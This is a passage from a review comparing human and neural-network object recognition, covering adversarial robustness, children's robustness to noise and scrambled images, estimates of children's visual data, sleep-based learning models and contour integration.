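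Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that some attacks change what an image shows. They classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid because the labelled object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the human judges gave the same wrong answer. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the estimate for humans is 96.46%.

Three team members are a very small sample, and they knew what the study was about. The estimate also assumes that people would make no mistakes on images they never judged. Most importantly, the attack programs searched for changes that would mislead the network, so the human score doesn't show how well people would cope with changes designed to mislead them.

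### Results from 2025 and 2026

The 2024 record still seems to stand. *VanillaBench* (July 2026), an analysis of RobustBench, the main public ranking of adversarially trained networks, lists 98 such networks for this CIFAR-10 test, none newer than 2024. On ImageNet photographs, four of the strongest networks have robust accuracies of 42% to 62%, even though the changes allowed there are at most half as large.

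Training on web-scale collections has not removed the weakness. Salvatore and colleagues note that CLIP, which came close to people on ordinary distortions, is also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. They propose that the images a network confidently assigns to one class, such as "cat", fill almost the whole space of possible images, so any picture of a dog has a "cat" image very close by. To test this, they generated many such images and estimated in how many independent directions they vary. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Most of the generated images look like noise to people.

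Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had fewer such directions, but even the best had about 250. This correlation does not prove that the geometry causes the weakness. The comparison with people probably overstates the difference, because people recognise cats in drawings and noisy pictures as well as in ordinary photographs.

Most evidence on larger training sets concerns changes that people can easily see. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 networks trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They attacked the networks with coloured masks, added objects, corruptions and changes of style. The attacks' success rate was only about 3 percentage points lower for networks trained on ten times as much data. Part of this small gain may come from network size, since networks trained on more data also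 tended to be larger. Six people with unlimited time stayed above 93% accuracy on the masked images.

Adversarially trained networks do not necessarily share people's categories either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images that two such networks confidently assigned to different classes, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four networks tested agreed with people about half the time. The average had to be 50%, because each person's answer matched exactly one of the two networks, but no network did clearly better than the others. In a fairer test, 17 networks that had played no part in making the images agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

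### Effects on people

Perturbations made for networks can also influence people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people images for about 65 milliseconds, followed by noise masks, and asked them to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog. The researchers had computed the perturbations to mislead ten networks at once, with the networks' input blurred roughly as the eye would blur it. In trials where one of the two answers was correct, the perturbations changed colour values by up to 32 levels, four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit.

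Any visible change might make an image harder to recognise, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested the same perturbations flipped upside down. The flipped perturbations hardly affected the networks. People made more errors with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones, which shows that the pattern mattered as well as its strength. In another condition, where neither of the answers offered was correct and the changes were slightly larger, at up to 40 levels, people tended to choose the answer that the perturbation favoured.

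In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported effect sizes for what appears to be the same experiment, then tested smaller changes without a time limit. In one new experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture, each altered towards a different wrong class. They were asked, for example, which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. The table gives Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

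| Task | Largest change (levels out of 255) | Result | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object after a brief view | 32 | Errors 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with flipped perturbations | 0.66 |
| Cat or dog, no time limit | 32 | 13.5% errors, against 8.9% with flipped perturbations | 0.45 |
| Choose between two altered versions, no time limit | 2 | 52% chose the version the perturbation favoured (chance is 50%) | 0.18 |

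In the last task, a network that had not been used to compute the perturbations chose the favoured version 85.3% of the time. People's bias was reliable but tiny by comparison, and it appeared only when they had no better basis for choosing. When they had to name the object, they made few mistakes even with changes of 16 levels.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports stronger effects. In that study, small perturbations computed with adversarially trained networks could strongly change which category people saw, while those computed with ordinary networks did not. The study limited the total change to an image, not the change to each pixel, so its perturbations are not directly comparable with those in the table. Its result is still consistent with Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that their judges made the same mistakes as the record network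 on some images.

Researchers disagree about how similarly people and networks interpret more unusual images, such as patterns that look meaningless but that a network confidently labels. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people can often guess the network's label. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that this agreement fell almost to chance after controlling for the choice of images and answers, and attributed much of the agreement to educated guesses based on features such as colour.

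### Whether the match with people extends to attacks

The human and network scores come from unequal tests. An attack program can inspect a network's weights and search for the image change that harms its performance most. Nobody can do this with a human brain, so researchers test people with perturbations made for networks and hope they also affect people. People may resist these perturbations because human vision is more robust, or because the perturbations are poorly matched to human vision. Elsayed and colleagues did not rule out either explanation. Human robustness to perturbations designed for people is unknown, and it could be much lower than the 90% estimate.

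Even with this uncertainty, present evidence indicates that networks match human robustness to many ordinary distortions but not to perturbations designed to mislead them. People barely react to changes of a few levels that reverse the answers of ordinary networks, including those trained on hundreds of millions of web images. Adversarial training narrows the gap, but after training on 300 million synthetic images, the best network still failed under attack on about a quarter of CIFAR-10's tiny photographs.

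## What 146 children could recognise, and how many images they had seen

Most of the networks that came close to human accuracy on noise and other ordinary distortions had trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. But adults have been looking at the world for decades, so their robustness might also come from large amounts of experience.

Huber and colleagues studied children to test whether human robustness requires a very large amount of visual experience. If it does, young children should have little robustness and should improve as they grow up. If robustness instead comes from efficient processing or from a helpful inductive bias (a built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others), even young children should recognise distorted objects well.

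Most earlier research on how object recognition develops concerned children under two. Huber and colleagues knew of only one study that had systematically followed children after that age. In that study, six-year-olds had mastered simple tasks such as telling shapes apart, but children kept getting better at harder tasks up to age 11. The tests used few pictures and no measured levels of distortion, so nobody could compare the results with those of networks.

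### A recognition test for four-year-olds

The participants were 146 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15, from 17 schools in Bern, Switzerland, and nine adults. Each person took part in one of three experiments: 48 children saw noisy pictures, 46 saw eidolons, and 52 saw cue-conflict images. Three adults took part in each experiment. The participants gave 23,474 answers in total.

The researchers adapted the Tübingen test so that a four-year-old could do it. After each picture and its mask, the child pointed to one of 16 icons on a laminated sheet, and the experimenter entered the answer. They made the test a game about a spy, detective, scientist or safari guide who trained for the job and earned coins and stars. To explain the distortions, they told the children that someone had spilled salt and pepper on the pictures or left them out in the rain.

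Children could stop after every 20 pictures. In the noise experiment, the youngest children judged about 80 pictures on average, while every adult judged all 320.

The noise experiment applied salt-and-pepper noise to 10%, 20% or 35% of the pixels. The eidolon experiment scrambled pictures at three strengths, set by a value called reach (4, 8 or 16). Both experiments also included undistorted greyscale pictures.

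Five networks classified the same pictures. Four belong to the ResNet family and were trained on increasingly large datasets: ResNeXt (1.3 million images), BiT-M (14 million), SWSL (940 million) and SWAG (3.6 billion). Each of these four was the most robust network of its kind on the 2021 benchmark. The fifth, VGG-19, is an older and simpler network trained on 1.3 million images.

### Accuracy at each age

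The table shows accuracy without distortion and at the two stronger levels of each distortion. For people, the figure in brackets is normalised accuracy, the share of their undistorted accuracy that they kept under distortion. The networks recognised nearly all the undistorted pictures, so their accuracy and normalised accuracy are almost the same.

| Observer | No noise | 20% noise | 35% noise | No eidolon distortion | Reach 8 | Reach 16 |
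|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 4–6 | 71% | 58% (82%) | 31% (43%) | 77% | 55% (72%) | 29% (38%) |
| Ages 7–9 | 91% | 66% (73%) | 45% (50%) | 91% | 70% (76%) | 43% (47%) |
| Ages 10–12 | 93% | 66% (71%) | 46% (49%) | 94% | 71% (76%) | 45% (48%) |
| Ages 13–15 | 94% | 73% (78%) | 51% (54%) | 96% | 79% (82%) | 53% (55%) |
| Adults | 96% | 72% (75%) | 53% (55%) | 99% | 88% (89%) | 55% (55%) |
| VGG-19 | 98% | 6% | 8% | 96% | 30% | 10% |
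| ResNeXt | 99% | 29% | 8% | 99% | 50% | 26% |
| BiT-M | 99% | 79% | 59% | 100% | 50% | 18% |
| SWSL | 100% | 71% | 48% | 100% | 61% | 18% |
| SWAG | 100% | 96% | 76% | 100% | 69% | 23% |

Accuracy rose with age, most sharply between the two youngest groups. But the youngest children also recognised fewer undistorted pictures. Huber and colleagues therefore rely on normalised accuracy when they conclude that 4- to 6-year-olds are about as robust as adults to noise, and very nearly as robust to eidolons.

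This conclusion fits moderate noise well. With 20% noise, the youngest children kept 82% of their accuracy and adults kept 75%. At the strongest levels, however, the youngest kept less than adults did, 43% against 55% for noise and 38% against 55% for eidolons. Guessing also raises the youngest children's normalised accuracy. If we subtract the 6.25% that guessing would give before normalising, the figures for the strongest noise become 38% for the youngest children and 52% for adults. The gap between children and adults is much smaller from about age seven.

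The scores are also less certain than the paper suggests, because its 95% confidence intervals are less than half as wide as its own formula gives. For the youngest children on the strongest noise, the paper's margin is 2.4 percentage points, but the formula gives 5.1. With the wider intervals, the ranges for 7- to 9-year-olds and adults overlap on the strongest noise, while the youngest children still clearly beat ResNeXt. Even the wider intervals treat every answer as independent, although each adult score comes from only three people.

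The researchers used only photographs that adults had previously recognised, to avoid frustrating the children. This probably raised the adults' scores too, so their lead over young children and networks may be larger than it would be on a random selection of photographs.

The networks' results differ sharply between the two distortions. Over the two stronger levels of each, SWAG averaged 86% on noise, compared with 62% for adults, but only 46% on eidolons, compared with 71% for adults. At the strongest eidolon level, no network scored higher than the youngest children. The best networks in the 2021 benchmark had beaten people on eidolons, but that study included other kinds of network, showed each picture for less time and did not select pictures in this way.

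### Clocks and knives

The youngest children did almost as well as adults on some categories, such as airplanes, but poorly on others. They recognised 36% of undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults, and also had trouble with knives. They remained accurate on several categories even under the heaviest noise.

Huber and colleagues conclude that children gradually learn more categories but do not change how they recognise objects. This would explain why overall accuracy rises with age while normalised accuracy rises much less. But the figures for single categories are rough, because the youngest children gave only about 40 answers per category on undistorted pictures. Clocks alone account for about a sixth of the overall gap between the youngest children and adults on these pictures.

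### Shape bias and shared errors

To look for a change of strategy more directly, the researchers showed children 240 cue-conflict images mixed with 160 ordinary photographs. Shape bias was high at every age:

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Ages 4–6 | 88% |
| Ages 7–9 | 91% |
| Ages 10–12 | 94% |
| Ages 13–15 | 93% |
| Adults | 97% |
| VGG-19 | 8% |
| ResNeXt | 26% |
| BiT-M | 57% |
| SWSL | 56% |
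| SWAG | 35% or 45% |

SWAG has two possible values because the paper lists 45% shape answers and 65% texture answers, which add up to more than 100%. Both values are below those of BiT-M and SWSL, so the preference for shape did not always increase with the number of training images. The children's preference for shape may partly reflect how hard the textures were to recognise, a problem that Kim and colleagues later found with adults.

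Children and adults also tended to fail on the same noisy pictures, while networks tended to fail on different ones. Error consistency, measured by average kappa, was 0.361 between people of different age groups and 0.127 between people and networks. Consistency between the age groups rose as the noise got stronger.

Part of this difference comes from accuracy. At the strongest noise, VGG-19 was right on 8% of pictures and adults on 53%. With accuracies that far apart, kappa can't rise above about 0.13, even if adults recognise every picture that VGG-19 does. ResNeXt had the same low accuracy. The limit was about 0.56 for the youngest children and adults, and about 0.52 for SWAG and adults. Comparing only networks with roughly human accuracy would therefore be more informative than averaging over all five.

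The individual kappa values are also very noisy, because Huber and colleagues calculated one for any two observers who had judged at least 20 of the same pictures, whereas Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials.

### Counting the images a child has seen

A network's training images are easy to count, but a child sees a continuous stream. Huber and colleagues divided this stream into fixations, the short periods when the eyes stay nearly still and take in most visual information. Their estimate is:

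number of fixations = waking seconds × fixations per second

A five-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day has been awake for about 79 million seconds (5 × 365 × 12 × 3,600). Children of this age fixate for about 390 milliseconds at a time when they look at pictures, which is 2.56 fixations per second. At that rate, the child has made about 200 million fixations.

But someone who looks at one toy for a minute makes more than a hundred fixations without seeing a hundred different things. Counting a new image every eight seconds reduces the five-year-old's total to about 10 million images.

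The researchers used data on children's sleep and eye movements to make four estimates for each age group:

| Age group | Every fixation | About every second | About every 8 seconds | "Every minute" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | 254 million | 85 million | 10.6 million | 4.2 million |
| 7–9 | 405 million | 135 million | 16.9 million | 6.8 million |
| 10–12 | 571 million | 190 million | 23.8 million | 9.5 million |
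| 13–15 | 779 million | 259 million | 32.4 million | 13.0 million |
| Adults | 2,024 million | 675 million | 84.3 million | 33.7 million |

They regard one image per fixation as a natural maximum and the other three rates as reasonable guesses. In *Out-of-distribution robustness*, an earlier workshop version of the study, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2021) counted one image every two seconds and estimated that the youngest group had seen about 50 million images.

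Some of the published figures are probably too high. The total for the youngest group is based on 99.4 million waking seconds at an average age of 5.1 years, or nearly 15 hours awake per day, although the researchers give 11.5 hours for babies in their first year. The "every minute" column is mislabelled. Its figures are the number of fixations divided by 60, but a five-year-old makes 60 fixations in about 23 seconds. One image per minute would give 1.7 million images for the youngest group instead of 4.2 million.

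Both problems inflate the estimates of how much children have seen, so correcting them would strengthen the conclusion that children need little data. The adult estimates are rougher still, because no fixation times were available for adults in this task. The researchers instead fitted a straight line to the children's data and extended it to age 28.

### How children's data compares with a network's

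Huber and colleagues compare the two higher human estimates with a network's sample size, which counts repeated images, and the two lower estimates with its dataset size. The table shows the highest estimate and the eight-second estimate for people. Robustness is accuracy averaged over the two stronger levels of both distortions. Average normalised accuracy is in brackets.

| Observer | Robustness | Fixations or sample size | One image per 8 seconds or dataset size |
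|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 4–6 | 43% (59%) | 254 million | 10.6 million |
| Ages 7–9 | 56% (62%) | 405 million | 16.9 million |
| Ages 13–15 | 64% (67%) | 779 million | 32.4 million |
| Adults | 67% (69%) | 2.0 billion | 84.3 million |
| VGG-19 | 13% (14%) | 95 million | 1.3 million |
| ResNeXt | 28% (28%) | 115 million | 1.3 million |
| BiT-M | 51% (52%) | 420 million | 14 million |
| SWSL | 49% (49%) | 978 million | 940 million |
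| SWAG | 66% (66%) | 7.2 billion | 3.6 billion |

SWAG was about as robust as the 13- to 15-year-olds. It was shown 7.2 billion images during training, about nine times the highest estimate for these teenagers, which counts their roughly 779 million fixations as images. If they are assumed to have seen one image per second, SWAG used about 28 times as much data. The ratio also depends on the age group, and is 3.6 for adults, who were about equally robust.

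VGG-19 and ResNeXt had sample sizes between the two higher estimates for the youngest children, but their robustness was 15 to 30 percentage points lower than the children's.

BiT-M, the exception, was about as robust as a six- or seven-year-old, and its 14 million different images are close to what a child of that age has seen at one image every eight seconds. (The paper's text gives the rate as one every second, but its table lists at least 85 million images at that rate.) Huber and colleagues find that BiT-M needs substantially more data than people by sample size, but this depends on which of the higher estimates for people one uses. At one image per second, a seven-year-old has seen only about 115 million images, compared with BiT-M's 420 million, but a child of that age has made roughly 350 million fixations, which is not far below BiT-M's total.

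The exception also depends on the measure of robustness. In normalised accuracy, BiT-M scored 52%, below the 59% of even the youngest children. Huber and colleagues put the absolute scores in the main text because these show a smaller human advantage.

The type of distortion makes a bigger difference. The human advantage in data efficiency is large for eidolons but not evident for salt-and-pepper noise. On eidolons, the youngest children averaged 42% and BiT-M 34%. SWAG, with 7.2 billion samples, reached only 46%. On the two stronger levels of noise, BiT-M averaged 69% and adults 62%, although adults had seen more images than BiT-M by all but the lowest of the comparable estimates. At one image per eight seconds, adults had seen 84 million images, against BiT-M's dataset size of 14 million. At one per second, they had seen 675 million, against its sample size of 420 million.

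BiT-M and SWSL were about equally robust, although SWSL was trained on 67 times as many different images. Their sample sizes, which count repeats, differ by a factor of only 2.3. This suggests that repeats matter, perhaps because data augmentation alters each picture slightly each time it is shown. The number of weights in a network was not clearly linked to robustness.

The choice of networks may also have favoured people, because Huber and colleagues considered only networks based on ResNet. They write that other networks would have shown an even larger gap, since they had picked the most robust ones for each dataset size. In the 2021 benchmark, however, the transformer ViT-L, trained on 1.3 million images, was about as accurate on average as the SWSL network, trained on 940 million. Nobody has yet compared ViT-L with these children on the same pictures.

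### What the estimate leaves open

A fixation and a training photograph may not be comparable units. A toddler sees a few objects very often and most others rarely, so many fixations are repeated views of the same object, such as a cup. Those views might add little, or they might be what a child needs to learn how a cup looks from every side. People also move their eyes to where they expect useful information, while a network trains on whatever images its dataset contains.

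The lack of children under four is a bigger problem for choosing between the two hypotheses. A four-year-old has already made more than 150 million fixations, so becoming robust could still have required a great deal of experience. The study shows that later experience makes a modest difference. Between the youngest group and adults, the estimated number of fixations rose eightfold, but average normalised accuracy rose only from 59% to 69%. Huber and colleagues left out younger children because those children would have needed a different test, and agree that studying infants could help to separate the effects of evolution and experience.

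### Three possible explanations

Huber and colleagues compare robustness in people and networks to convergent evolution, in which different lineages evolve the same ability separately, as bats, birds and insects did with flight. People and networks might likewise both recognise distorted objects but have learned to do so in different ways. Unlike networks, people may have been under evolutionary pressure to learn from little data, because a child cannot see billions of images before needing to spot food or predators in poor light.

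The comparison holds better for overall scores than for scores on each type of distortion, because SWAG did much better than adults on noise and much worse on eidolons.

Huber and colleagues offer three explanations for why people might need less data, none of which their experiment tests. One is that children get better data. They see a continuous stream from their own point of view and can touch, turn and hear many of the objects in it. The researchers cite a study in which networks trained on both vision and touch depended less on viewpoint than networks trained on vision alone. Other researchers have tested this explanation more directly by training networks on video from cameras worn by children.

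People may also start with more useful inductive biases. A child who expects objects to obey physical laws might learn from one toy that shadows change how a thing looks without changing what it is, and apply this to every other object. A network without that expectation might have to learn the effect of shadows from many examples. Evolution could have built such expectations into the brain. The same research group later tested people and networks on learning the same new objects, which reduces the difference in prior experience.

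The third explanation is that people make some of their own training data. While dreaming or imagining, the brain might combine stored memories into new images and learn from them. People would then also rely on a large dataset, but the brain would generate much of it.

Replay would have had to generate roughly 30 to 40 images for every second the 13- to 15-year-olds had slept to make up the whole difference between their 779 million fixations and SWAG's 7.2 billion samples. The hypothesis does not require an exact match, because a generated image could be more or less useful than a real one, and people can also imagine things while awake.

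### A model of learning during sleep

To show how learning from dreams could work, Huber and colleagues point to a computer model by Deperrois, Petrovici and colleagues (2022), in *Learning cortical representations through perturbed and adversarial dreaming*. The model has an encoder, which turns a small image into a list of 256 numbers, and a generator, which turns such a list back into an image. A simple memory, standing in for the brain's hippocampus, stores the lists. The model learns in three repeating phases:

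1. **Wakefulness.** The encoder processes real images, and the generator learns to reconstruct them from the lists. The encoder also has an output that learns to label these images as coming from outside.
2. **Non-REM sleep.** The generator recreates an image from one stored list, and the program covers parts of it with grey squares. The encoder learns to produce the original list from the partly covered image.
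3. **REM sleep**, the phase in which people have their most vivid dreams. The program mixes two stored lists with random noise, and the generator makes a new image from the mixture. The encoder learns to label this image as coming from inside, while the generator learns to make images that the encoder will mistake for real ones.

Deperrois and colleagues trained the model without labels on CIFAR-10 photographs and on pictures of house numbers. They then trained a simple classifier to name each image from its list of 256 numbers. The classifier was right on about 59% of new CIFAR-10 images and 79% of house numbers.

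Removing REM sleep made the model learn more slowly and lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers. Removing non-REM sleep hardly affected accuracy on complete images, but it made accuracy fall much faster as grey squares covered more of the picture. The researchers call the non-REM process "dream augmentation" because it resembles data augmentation but does not require the model to store the original images.

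These results are limited evidence for the replay hypothesis because the robustness test used the same kind of grey squares as the non-REM phase. Deperrois and colleagues did not report tests with noise or eidolons. Like the networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on a single distortion, the model might not be robust to other kinds.

Dreams made from random noise alone worked about as well as dreams that combined noise with two memories, so mixing memories was also unnecessary. Dreams that replayed a single memory in the REM phase did worse, which suggests that new images helped.

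The model predicts that animals without normal non-REM sleep will have trouble recognising partly hidden objects but not fully visible ones. It also predicts that long-term loss of REM sleep will make an object's identity harder to read from activity in the higher visual areas of the brain. Biologists could test both predictions. In a later review, *Learning beyond sensations*, Deperrois, Petrovici and Senn (2023) argue that internally generated experiences may shape the brain's representations as much as real ones do.

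An earlier paper, *Biologically inspired sleep algorithm for artificial neural networks* (2019), compares sleep with extra data more directly. A network learned to classify handwritten digits and simple patches, then went through a phase modelled on sleep. Afterwards it recognised noisy and blurred versions of the images much better. The same kind of network also did well without sleep if its training set was much larger, so sleep could replace some training data, at least with these very simple images.

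Neither study measured how much data a sleep phase saves when a network learns to recognise objects in photographs. To find out, researchers could train networks with and without a sleep phase on photograph collections of different sizes, then test them on distortions absent from both the photographs and the dreams.

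## Recognising objects from broken outlines

The noisy and scrambled pictures in Huber and colleagues' study still showed the whole object, but in daily life something in front of an object often hides part of it. To recognise the object, people have to treat the separate pieces of outline they can see as parts of one shape, an ability known as contour integration. Outline drawings test this ability well because they contain no surface texture for a network to rely on.

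### Preschoolers and brief outlines

Huber and colleagues tested no children under four, but Vladislav Ayzenberg and colleagues tested children aged 3 to 5 in *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children* (2025). They showed the children outlines of objects for as little as 100 milliseconds, with a mask before and after each one. The children could identify objects even when the outlines were disrupted, and they did better than most of the networks in the study.

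*Fast and robust visual recognition young children* (Ayzenberg and Lourenco, 2024), an earlier conference paper, gives results by age for 128 children. Each child saw one kind of outline: complete, perturbed (with a distorted contour) or deleted (with parts of the contour missing). The outline appeared for 100 to 300 milliseconds, and the child then chose between two answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

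Four- and five-year-olds scored above chance with every kind of outline at every duration. Three-year-olds did so at every duration with complete outlines, but only at 200 milliseconds with perturbed outlines and only at 250 milliseconds with deleted ones. Children who can recognise perturbed outlines at 200 milliseconds should also recognise them at 250, so the groups were probably too small to show reliable differences between durations. The 2025 abstract, however, reports that three-year-olds succeeded with disrupted outlines at 100 milliseconds.

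Ayzenberg and Lourenco gave networks the same two-way choice by training a simple classifier on each network's internal description of ordinary photographs, for example of airplanes and cars, and then testing it on the outlines. They tried six types of classifier with different numbers of photographs and kept the best result, which gave the networks an advantage.

Four of the networks were versions of VOneNet, whose first stage imitates the brain's primary visual cortex. Two were feedforward, passing signals once from input to output, and two were recurrent. One of each kind trained on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs, and the other on a restyled version with less reliable textures. The researchers also tested a vision transformer and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, both designed for accuracy rather than resemblance to the brain.

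The networks mostly matched only the youngest children, at the shortest durations or with deleted outlines, and rarely matched four- or five-year-olds. Recurrent versions of VOneNet generally did better than feedforward ones, and training on restyled images also helped. A recurrent VOneNet with 55 million weights did at least as well as ConvNeXt, which had 198 million weights and had trained on about 14 million images. Recurrence therefore seems to make up for some of the difference in size and training data, but it did not close the gap with children. A recurrent network also does more computation on each image than a feedforward network of the same size, so its advantage may come from the extra computation rather than the feedback itself.

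### More examples than a child could see

According to the abstract of the 2025 paper, the only networks that matched children had received more object examples than a child could experience. In Temple University's *New research reveals superior visual perception in humans compared with AI* (2025), Ayzenberg concluded that human vision is far more data-efficient than current AI. He proposed using the study as a benchmark to test whether networks can do as well as a three-year-old with less data than before.

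The case for children's data efficiency is strong if researchers count different objects, but weaker if they count every view. By Huber and colleagues' highest estimate, children aged 4 to 6 have made about 254 million fixations, many more than the 14 million images in ConvNeXt's training set, but many of those fixations are repeated views of the same few objects. Aubret and Triesch, in *Do vision models perceive objects like toddlers?* (2025), estimate that toddlers see several orders of magnitude fewer different objects than current networks do. For instance, toddlers have probably seen fewer than a tenth as many different platypuses or sea snakes as ImageNet contains.

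### Recognition that matures late

Preschoolers can recognise briefly shown outlines, but other difficult images remain hard for them until much later. In *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood*, Milne, Lisi and colleagues (2024) used two-tone images, which they made by blurring a greyscale photograph and turning every part of it black or white. This merges shadows with objects and removes many outlines. Adults often can't tell what such an image shows until they see the original photograph, after which they can hardly help recognising it.

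The researchers showed 20 two-tone images to 13 adults and 72 children aged 4 to 12. Participants first tried to name what they saw in each one. The image then changed gradually into the original photograph and back, and participants had to touch two features in the two-tone version, such as a cowboy's hat and a horse's ear.

Before seeing the photographs, 4- to 5-year-olds named 26% of the two-tone images correctly and adults named 63%. Children aged 10 to 12 did about as well as adults. Vocabulary can't explain the difference, because all age groups were good at naming the original photographs, and the researchers excluded the few that a participant named wrongly.

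The photograph also helped young children less. Once adults had seen it, they could find the features equally well whether or not they had recognised the two-tone image at first. The youngest children still did much worse on images they hadn't recognised at first. When asked for the cowboy's hat, many touched a hat-shaped patch somewhere else, although the photograph had just shown them where the hat was. Adults never made this mistake on any of the eight features where it was possible. Milne and colleagues conclude that young children relied on local shapes instead of fitting the parts into a whole.

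These results are compatible with the preschool study because the tasks differed. Ayzenberg and colleagues had children choose between two answers and tested whether they did better than guessing. Milne and colleagues asked children to name the image without any options and compared them with adults. Two-tone images also contain misleading edges from shadows, which a viewer has to separate from the object's outline. Together, the studies suggest that children can recognise objects from incomplete outlines by about age four, but take several more years to use what they know about a scene to interpret an ambiguous image. This later development may depend on experience, the growth of long-range connections in the brain, or both.

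Milne and colleagues gave the same images to three networks trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. AlexNet recognised none of the two-tone images. CORnet-S, a small network with feedback connections, came close to the 4- to 5-year-olds, and NASNet-Large, a deep feedforward network, matched them. No network reached the adult level. NASNet-Large's confidence in the right answer also tended to be higher for images that the youngest children found easier (r = 0.84).

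To test whether networks benefit from prior knowledge, the researchers included two-tone versions of photographs from the training set. The networks did no better on these than on two-tone versions of new photographs. This is weak evidence that networks cannot use prior knowledge, because training on a photograph among a million others is very different from seeing it a moment before the test.

### Toddlers and simplified objects

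Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective* describes a test simple enough for toddlers, in which the child hears a word and picks the matching object from a small set of pictures. The pictures show eight familiar categories in five forms: realistic images, silhouettes, blurred images, "geons" (objects built from simple solids such as cylinders and blocks), and patches that show only a few local features.

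Children recognised silhouettes about as well as realistic images, and did worse on the other three forms. Overall shape seems to be enough for them to recognise objects, at least familiar ones. Larger networks generally did better on the same test, but their results depended strongly on the form of the image.

Networks have become better at recognising silhouettes. In 2016, Kubilius and colleagues found that networks were about 20% worse than people, but most of the models that Athreya and Malladi tested in 2026 were more accurate than people.

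Aubret and Triesch compared networks with toddlers on the simple solids by giving the networks three pictures at a time: a realistic image, a simplified object from the same category, and one from another category. They counted a network as correct if its internal description of the realistic image was closer to that of the matching object than to that of the other object. The best networks reached the estimated level of two-year-olds. That estimate comes from a different experiment, in which toddlers responded to spoken words, so the comparison shows only that the levels are roughly similar.

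The best networks also came close to toddlers in preferring shape over texture. One of them, DINOv2, was trained without labels or text. In children, vocabulary size strongly predicts this preference. Aubret and Triesch's result suggests that the preference can develop without language, though language may still help children develop it.

### Fifty people and 1,038 networks

Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison of contour integration, in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*. They turned photographs of everyday objects, such as pans, boots and bananas, into outlines, then replaced these with separate fragments. The number of fragments ranged from 12% to 100% of the maximum that would fit without overlapping.

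The fragments were either segments, which are short lines that follow the direction of the outline, or phosphenes, which are dots that mark positions along the outline but have no direction. If observers join fragments by following their direction, they should recognise more objects drawn with segments than with phosphenes.

Fifty people took part, half with each kind of fragment. As in the Tübingen test, they saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then a mask for another 200. They then chose from 12 categories, so guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. They saw the most incomplete drawings first, so practice could have helped them with the easier ones. Ten other people who saw only the drawings with the most fragments did equally well, so practice probably made little difference.

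The researchers tested networks in two ways. In the zero-shot test, they mapped each network's usual ImageNet answers to the 12 categories. In the decoder-fit test, they trained a simple classifier on the network's internal description of 120 other fragmented images. The second test therefore included training on labelled examples, which people did not get.

The researchers fitted a line to the results for people:

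accuracy = 0.29 × ln(*x*) − 0.51

Here *x* is the percentage of fragments shown. The line for decoder-fit networks had a slope of 0.09 and an intercept of 0.03, and the line for zero-shot networks had a slope of 0.04 and an intercept of −0.03. The table shows the accuracy each line predicts. The network figures are for the 528 networks that other researchers had already trained.

| Observer | 12% of fragments | 35% of fragments | 100% of fragments | Gain from doubling the fragments |
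|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21% | 52% | 83% | 20 points |
| Decoder-fit networks, average | 25% | 35% | 44% | 6 points |
| Zero-shot networks, average | 7% | 11% | 15% | 3 points |

With very few fragments, people did no better than the decoder-fit networks, but each added fragment helped people much more. Both people and most networks recognised nearly all the objects in complete outlines and colour photographs, so the difficulty came from the missing parts of the outlines.

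### The effect of more training data

To see what made some networks better than others, Lonnqvist and colleagues trained another 514 networks, some on only a few hundred images. Across all 1,038 decoder-fit networks, accuracy correlated strongly with the number of different training images (r = 0.814) and much more weakly with the amount of computation per image (r = 0.334). The type of network mattered less than either.

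Only networks trained on about 5 billion images began to approach human performance. Averaged over all the images, including complete outlines and photographs, the best decoder-fit network scored 55% and people scored 59%. The best zero-shot network scored 36%. Five billion images is about 20 times the highest estimate of how many fixations children aged 4 to 6 have made.

The exception was GPT-4o, a multimodal chat model, which came close to human accuracy without extra training when given the same instructions as the human participants. OpenAI has not published how many images GPT-4o was trained on, so this result can't show how much data the ability requires.

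The correlation does not show that the number of images alone produced the improvement. Some of the networks were trained on only a few hundred images, and such a wide range of dataset sizes tends to strengthen a correlation. The training sets also differ in the kinds of images they contain. Those with more than about 14 million images mostly come from the web and probably contain many more drawings than ImageNet does, perhaps including some with dotted or dashed outlines. Lonnqvist and colleagues made their own test images and kept them private until after the tests, so the training sets could not have included exact copies, but they could have included similar pictures. Fang and colleagues' experiments with CLIP showed how much the kind of image can matter.

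### A shared preference for directional fragments

People and networks recognised objects more accurately from segments than from phosphenes. The difference was large for people (Cohen's *d* = 1.96) and for decoder-fit networks (1.55), and smaller for zero-shot networks (0.84). Lonnqvist and colleagues call this gain in accuracy the integration bias. A network that recognises 60% of objects drawn with segments and 50% of those drawn with phosphenes has an integration bias of 10 percentage points.

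Networks trained on more data had a higher integration bias (r = 0.594), and those with the highest bias came closest to human accuracy. Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that networks learn contour integration from large amounts of data, without researchers having to build it in.

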